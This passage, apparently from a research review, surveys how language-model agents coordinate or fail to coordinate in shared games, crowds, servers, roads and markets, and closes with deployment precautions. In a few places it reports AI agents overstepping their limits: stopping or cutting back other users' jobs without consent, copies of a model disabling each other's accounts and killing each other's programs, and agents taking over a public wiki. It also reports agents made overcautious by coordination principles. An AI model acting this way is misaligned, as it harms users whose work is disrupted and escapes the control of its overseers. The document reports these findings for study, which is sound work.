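Hayler and colleagues wrote principles instructing agents to reject any signalling code or role assignment that they could just as well reverse. Agents given these principles solved the cat-and-dog game. In a test with four models, every pair scored 5 points in every game.

In other games, the principles made agents too cautious. In a ten-round version, players could use early results to work out a code for the remaining rounds. Without the principles, GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points when playing with itself. With them, it kept giving up points for certainty and scored 50. In another game, a bridge collapsed if both agents stayed on it for more than one turn. The principles raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in that game from 14% to 30%, because each agent waited for the other to go first.

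This problem is hard to avoid, because the roles in a must-differ game between symmetric agents can always be swapped. Taken literally, the principles therefore rule out every solution. Yuan and colleagues tried the same statement in their own tasks. It raised success at dividing from 41% to 57%, but lowered success at sharing from 97% to 67%.

A search by language models produced a shorter statement that advises agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the original did, but the gains for other models were modest and didn't extend to all the tests.

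### Programs that work with strangers

Later in November, some of the same researchers reported much better results with newer models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write a program for a cooperative game, test it against itself and improve it. They told the models that the program would have to work with independently written partners and should avoid private conventions. Each model did this six times, in separate sessions with differently worded instructions, and the researchers then paired the resulting programs.

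The main test used six kitchens from a newer version of the Overcooked game. The table shows average scores over the six kitchens, calculated here from the published results. The first two rows are agents that learned by practice, without a language model.

| Program made by | Score with itself | Score with separately made partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play training | 142 | 15 |
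| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 147 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

The strongest models' programs performed almost as well with an unfamiliar partner. Programs by different models also worked well together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. In kitchens that require the players to form a convention during the game, the programs monitored their partner's actions and changed their own behaviour if a convention broke down. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several imaginary partners to test its program against.

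The models had probably read about Overcooked, but memory alone is unlikely to explain their performance. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, and the leading models also did well in two newly designed kitchens.

When Chirra and colleagues told the models only to maximise the score in self-play, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with themselves but lost more when paired with an unfamiliar program. More capable models are evidently better at both inventing private conventions and avoiding them, depending on the goal they are given.

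In the card game Hanabi, the programs scored around 19 points with separately written partners, compared with about 24 for the best specially trained agents. But language models can follow conventions that people have written down. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 points with a bot that plays by one such set of conventions. After Fable had read the conventions, their average rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. The best of the specially trained agents scored 5.6 with the bot.

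These results contradict the broader conclusion of Hayler and colleagues that programs written separately by language models coordinate poorly. Chirra and colleagues used both newer models and repeated testing, whereas the earlier study asked for a program in a single step, so the results don't show which change made the difference. A further comparison suggests that testing was essential for consistently good results, and the weaker models' scores suggest that ability also matters. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two best models in the one-round games, wrote some of the least successful programs.

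The study did not test the hardest case, in which two identical agents must choose different actions at the same moment with nothing to tell them apart. The kitchens gave the two players different roles, and the programs had separate instructions for each. In Hanabi, the players take turns. No language model made decisions during the games, so the study also provides little evidence about agents that have to choose on the spot without rehearsal.

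## Many deployed agents at once

In 1994, the economist Brian Arthur turned the must-differ game into a problem about crowds. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes his example, in which people in Santa Fe decide each week whether to go to a bar called El Farol. The bar is pleasant only if it isn't too full. They can't consult each other beforehand, so they have to predict attendance from past weeks.

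Suppose 100 people are each deciding whether to go to a bar that is pleasant with up to 60. If they all believe the same forecast, everyone goes when it is 60 or lower and nobody goes when it is higher, so the forecast is wrong even if the forecaster allows for people's reactions. In Arthur's model, people instead use different rules of thumb, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last month", and drop the ones that work badly. Their predictions then differ, and attendance stays near 60.

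In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem into the minority game. An odd number of agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. The agents see only which side won in the last few rounds. Researchers measure crowding by volatility, which is 1 if every agent tosses a fair coin and higher if agents tend to move together. When many agents share a short history, large groups end up using the same strategy, and volatility rises above 1. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), even simple agents can keep attendance close to capacity if their strategies are varied and uncorrelated.

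### What correlation does to a crowd

Suppose N agents each choose north or south with equal probability, and r is the correlation between any two agents' choices. Count each agent as 1 if it goes north and 0 if it goes south. Each agent then has a variance of 1/4, and each pair has a covariance of r/4. The variance of the number going north is the sum of the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, with each pair counted in both orders:

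N/4 + N(N − 1)r/4 = (N/4)(1 + (N − 1)r)

The table shows the result for 1,000 agents. The last column is the number of independent agents whose percentage split would vary as much as that of the 1,000.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number going north | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 52 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 159 | 10 |
| 1 | 500 | 1 |

If two robots' choices have a correlation r of 0.1, they would pass each other in the corridor 45% of the time instead of 50%, a difference that few tests would detect. Among a thousand agents, the same correlation makes swings in the share going north ten times larger than if the agents chose independently. Adding more agents doesn't eliminate these swings, because the standard deviation of the share never falls below √r/2, or about 16 percentage points when r is 0.1.

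Correlation can also be slightly negative. If a scheduler sends a random half of the agents north and the rest south, each agent is still equally likely to go either way, but r is −1/999 and the split is always exactly 500 to 500.

The formula gives the size of the swings but not their pattern. A correlation of 0.1 could mean a moderate lean in every round, or that the agents choose independently in nine rounds out of ten and all make the same choice in the tenth. An operator with spare capacity might not notice the moderate lean, but the tenth round would overwhelm it.

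Agents can make correlated choices without communicating. Suppose each agent has the same probability q of choosing a particular side after seeing the latest news, and the favoured side varies from day to day. The correlation between their choices is then (2q − 1)², or about 0.1 when q is 66%. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) uses this relation to analyse a minority game with eleven language-model agents. When all eleven ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation was 0.16 and the volatility was 2.59, almost exactly the predicted value of 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6. Winners gained a point and losers lost one, and each agent lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with about 0.25 for agents that toss coins.

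Chong and colleagues also mixed Pro agents with agents running on a smaller model. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points more per round than the ten smaller-model agents, but when six of the eleven agents ran on Pro, they scored 0.33 points less than the other five. These results are tentative because the study ran each mixture only one to three times, and the single Pro agent's advantage could be due to chance.

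### How alike deployed models are

Copies of one model are an extreme case, so it matters how similar different models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

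*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models. When models missed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the fifteen scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Comparisons with random guessing exaggerate how unusual this agreement between models is, because people also tend to choose the same tempting wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs benefited from giving different answers. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people.

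The evidence from open-ended questions is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that more than 70 models often produce strikingly similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the paper had no human answers for comparison and used too easy a test of similarity. They also found that changing the prompt made answers more varied. Yet when they asked fifteen newer models for a metaphor about time, one of the least varied of their twelve topics, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

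Buying models from several vendors may add little variety. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between families on one set of questions, and at 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. In a larger test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed the same 5.2% of maths problems. This is about two and a half times the rate expected from the correlations between pairs, so checking models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together.

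Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied trading decisions by seven models. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remainder was more correlated between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. Both results come from only 21 pairs of models.

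An operator has to measure the correlation in the actual task, because none of these figures can replace r in the formula. Two models may fail the same exam questions and still split evenly between two servers, or they may fail different questions and choose the same server.

### Fifty copies and two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles El Farol. Every day, 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads. The travel time on each road was 20 + 80s minutes, where s is the share of drivers using it. An even split would give everyone a 60-minute trip, and if each agent tossed a coin, the average would be 60.8 minutes. Each agent knew its own recent travel times and was instructed to consider how others might react.

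| Daily message to all agents | Share who change roads each day | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 66% | 71 |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded | not given here | 64 |
| The tip and a warning that many others may follow it | 7% | 95 |

In one run with no message, 21 drivers took one road and 29 took the other on the first day. The next day the numbers were reversed, and the day after that they were 2 and 48. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every day, like the two robots that keep switching walls together.

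After the warning, each agent expected the others to take the recommended road and avoided it, so about 96% of them crowded onto the other one. The warning in effect added one step to every agent's reasoning, which only moved the crowd to the other side, as in the corridor. The agents did not switch roads for 100 rounds, although this was not a Nash equilibrium. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, any one driver on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

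Human drivers did much better. In twelve groups of 20 people, trips averaged about 62 minutes whether people were given the travel times or the warning, the same as if a group that size had chosen roads by tossing coins. Some people consistently followed the information and others did the opposite, which probably helped to balance traffic between the roads. In groups with 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to use the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

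The lock-in did not happen in every case. The warning added only about 3 minutes for copies of Claude Haiku and 5 for copies of Gemini. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason first reduced the average time under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck even with the tip alone.

### Retrying at the same moment

Computer networks have a similar problem after a failure. Suppose a server crashes and a thousand programs lose their connections at once. If each retries after one second, then two, then four, all thousand requests arrive together every time. Doubling the wait makes the bursts less frequent but no smaller. If each program instead retries at its own random moment within the next 20 seconds, the server receives about 50 requests a second. Engineers call this randomness jitter. They often combine it with a circuit breaker, which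 stops sending requests after repeated failures and later lets a few through to test whether the server has recovered.

Language-model agents can synchronize in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could do six jobs per round and server B two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A, the ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. This happened in all twelve groups. When the counts were hidden, rejected agents mostly retried A, and the jobs finished sooner.

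In a later test, nine agents had one round left after server A had recovered from a failure. Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. But with four of the five models, nearly all the agents that saw a record of A's recovery went to A, and they completed only about six. Telling them that nine agents were waiting didn't reliably spread them out.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme case, from an experiment where agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents set up programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

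### Duplicated work and idle agents

Similar agents also duplicate work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started to build a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When groups of 80 agents built such a game together, the groups running on two older Claude models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them. Groups running on two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files.

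Agents can also stall because none of them takes charge. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one set of tests, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team 30%, even though the team's agents could message each other. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

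The share of Sonnet agents that took at least one action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI and Qwen models were less passive, but they stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, so users would not necessarily want the more productive teams.

These agents were not symmetric, because they had different users and jobs. The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing every request. But adding a leader to the Claude teams improved results at every team size, which suggests that many agents stayed idle because nobody had decided whose jobs came first.

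### Investors that withdraw together

Correlation can also be harmful in a matching game if the agents match on the wrong action. Suppose 100 investors each put $1 into a fund that has to sell $1.20 of assets for every $1 it pays out early. If 40 investors withdraw, the fund sells $48 of assets and leaves $52 for the other 60, or about 87 cents each. If the remaining assets then grow by 10%, those who waited get about 95 cents each, less than the $1 that those who withdrew got. But if everyone waits, they all get $1.10.

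*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025), a draft paper for a conference at the Bank for International Settlements, simulated such a fund. When groups of 30 trial-and-error learners could observe the state of the economy, they tended to settle on a single outcome, even where theory allows either a rush to withdraw or waiting. When they could not observe it exactly, only some of them withdrew in middling conditions. They rushed to withdraw more often when the fund held risky bonds than when it held shares.

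This difference did not affect the behaviour of language models that reasoned about the situation. When early withdrawals were not too costly for the fund, the models withdrew only when withdrawing was efficient. When withdrawals were very costly, all the models failed to coordinate in some middling economic conditions. Anand and colleagues warn that identical learners can panic faster and more uniformly than a varied group of people. They also point out that regulators could plan for such predictable behaviour more easily.

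### Failures outside experiments

The best-documented cases in real markets involve older pricing software, such as the booksellers' runaway prices on Amazon and the higher margins at German petrol stations. There are records of the standoffs between driverless cars, but not of their causes.

The evidence is even thinner for language-model agents. Anthropic built one test around behaviour it had seen in real use, but gives no details of the original case, so that case remains an anecdote. In the test, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program in three different languages, and none knew about the others at first. They soon began to disable each other's accounts and stop each other's programs.

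Paliskara and colleagues cite better-documented incidents, including one in which OpenAI agents took over a public wiki. But those agents were pursuing a shared goal, and the incident is evidence of misbehaviour by groups of agents, not of a mutual prediction loop.

### Precautions for deployment

Agents that share a resource should have distinct identifiers that all of them can see, and a rule for choosing actions based on those identifiers. In the server experiment, giving each of the nine agents a different number, with no instructions, raised the jobs completed from 6.00 to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving all nine the same number lowered Sol's result to 5.12. Different numbers had no effect on Claude Haiku 5.5, which spread its requests only when it had an explicit rule.

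The numbers in that experiment were private and random, so even agents that followed the rule exactly averaged 7.46 jobs instead of eight. With public identifiers, the agents could put themselves in order. The first seven could then go to A and the last two to B, completing eight jobs every time. They would need an up-to-date list of which agents were still waiting.

Each agent should get its retry times from its own random source, since language models choose random numbers poorly and copies may share a seed. When Chong and colleagues put a private random number in each agent's prompt in the minority game, the stronger model's choices followed it only slightly more often than chance. The software that sends the requests should therefore apply the delay itself.

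Agents that share resources also need an order of priority. In another test by Paliskara and colleagues, four agents had to get their code changes through a shared testing system before a deadline. Teams delivered about 80% of the achievable value. That share rose to 97% when a leader and all the agents knew the order of priority and the leader dropped the last change at the start. The coordinator achieved 92% to 93%. A fixed order for picking up chopsticks likewise ended deadlock among the five language-model philosophers.

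Developers should test agents with copies of themselves and with independently built partners, in groups as large as the planned deployment. A test with four agents would have missed most of the idleness that appeared with sixteen. Tests should also present information exactly as the deployed system will. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of GPT agents synchronized when they saw numerical summaries of the others' positions but not when they saw histograms. Claude agents did the reverse when they had a stronger reason to align.

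Operators should log how often agents reverse their choices and how long they go without making progress. On the two roads, constant switching and lock-in both led to trips of about 95 minutes, so operators could not tell from average trip time alone which problem to fix. They could tell from the share of agents that changed roads, which was 99% with constant switching and 7% with lock-in.

Finally, agents that stay stuck past a time limit should hand the decision to someone outside the group. In Anthropic's test with three languages, 98% of runs with its Mythos 5 model ended in a truce, and the agents that reached one often asked for a human to step in. Most runs with two older models ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. A time limit would bring in a human even if the agents didn't ask for one.

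The outside decider also needs the right information. In a test with group orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which an Opus team had ignored one user's request. The team met the request in 46% of plain reruns, 47% when only a leader could confirm the order, and 73% when the agent could not confirm until it had read all its messages.

### Different models or one standard

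Using different models reduces the chance that all agents make the same mistake. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that replacing one copy of a model with a different model made the agents' failures less correlated in all six comparisons. Choosing the replacement from a different vendor had no consistent further effect, though the study tried only one replacement from the same vendor and one from another.

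Such variety would matter most when agents share the same false information, as a simulated market built by Ross and colleagues shows. Prices followed the true value of a share more closely as identical language-model traders replaced traders that acted at random. But when the language-model traders all read the same false commentary about that value, pricing errors grew to five to seven times the level with random traders alone.

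A shared standard has the advantage when agents only need to agree on who does what. Two cars at a one-lane bridge, for example, gain nothing from having different ideas about who goes first. A standard also works between agents that have never interacted. Its weakness is that any flaw in it affects every agent at once. If it set a fixed retry delay, agents that collided would retry together and collide again.

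Agents can combine the two approaches by sharing rules for priority, identifiers and time limits while using separate random numbers and different sources of information. Even identical models benefit from this. In the road experiment with 20 agents, trips averaged 65 minutes when five agents got the warning and the other fifteen got only the travel times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody got the warning and 95 when everybody did.

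Mixing models may also help, but this is less certain. In the minority game, volatility fell from 2.59 with eleven copies of the stronger model to 1.60 with six and 0.97 with three. However, the other agents in those mixtures ran on a smaller model that was already close to random, so the improvement may have come from its unpredictability rather than from the diversity of models.
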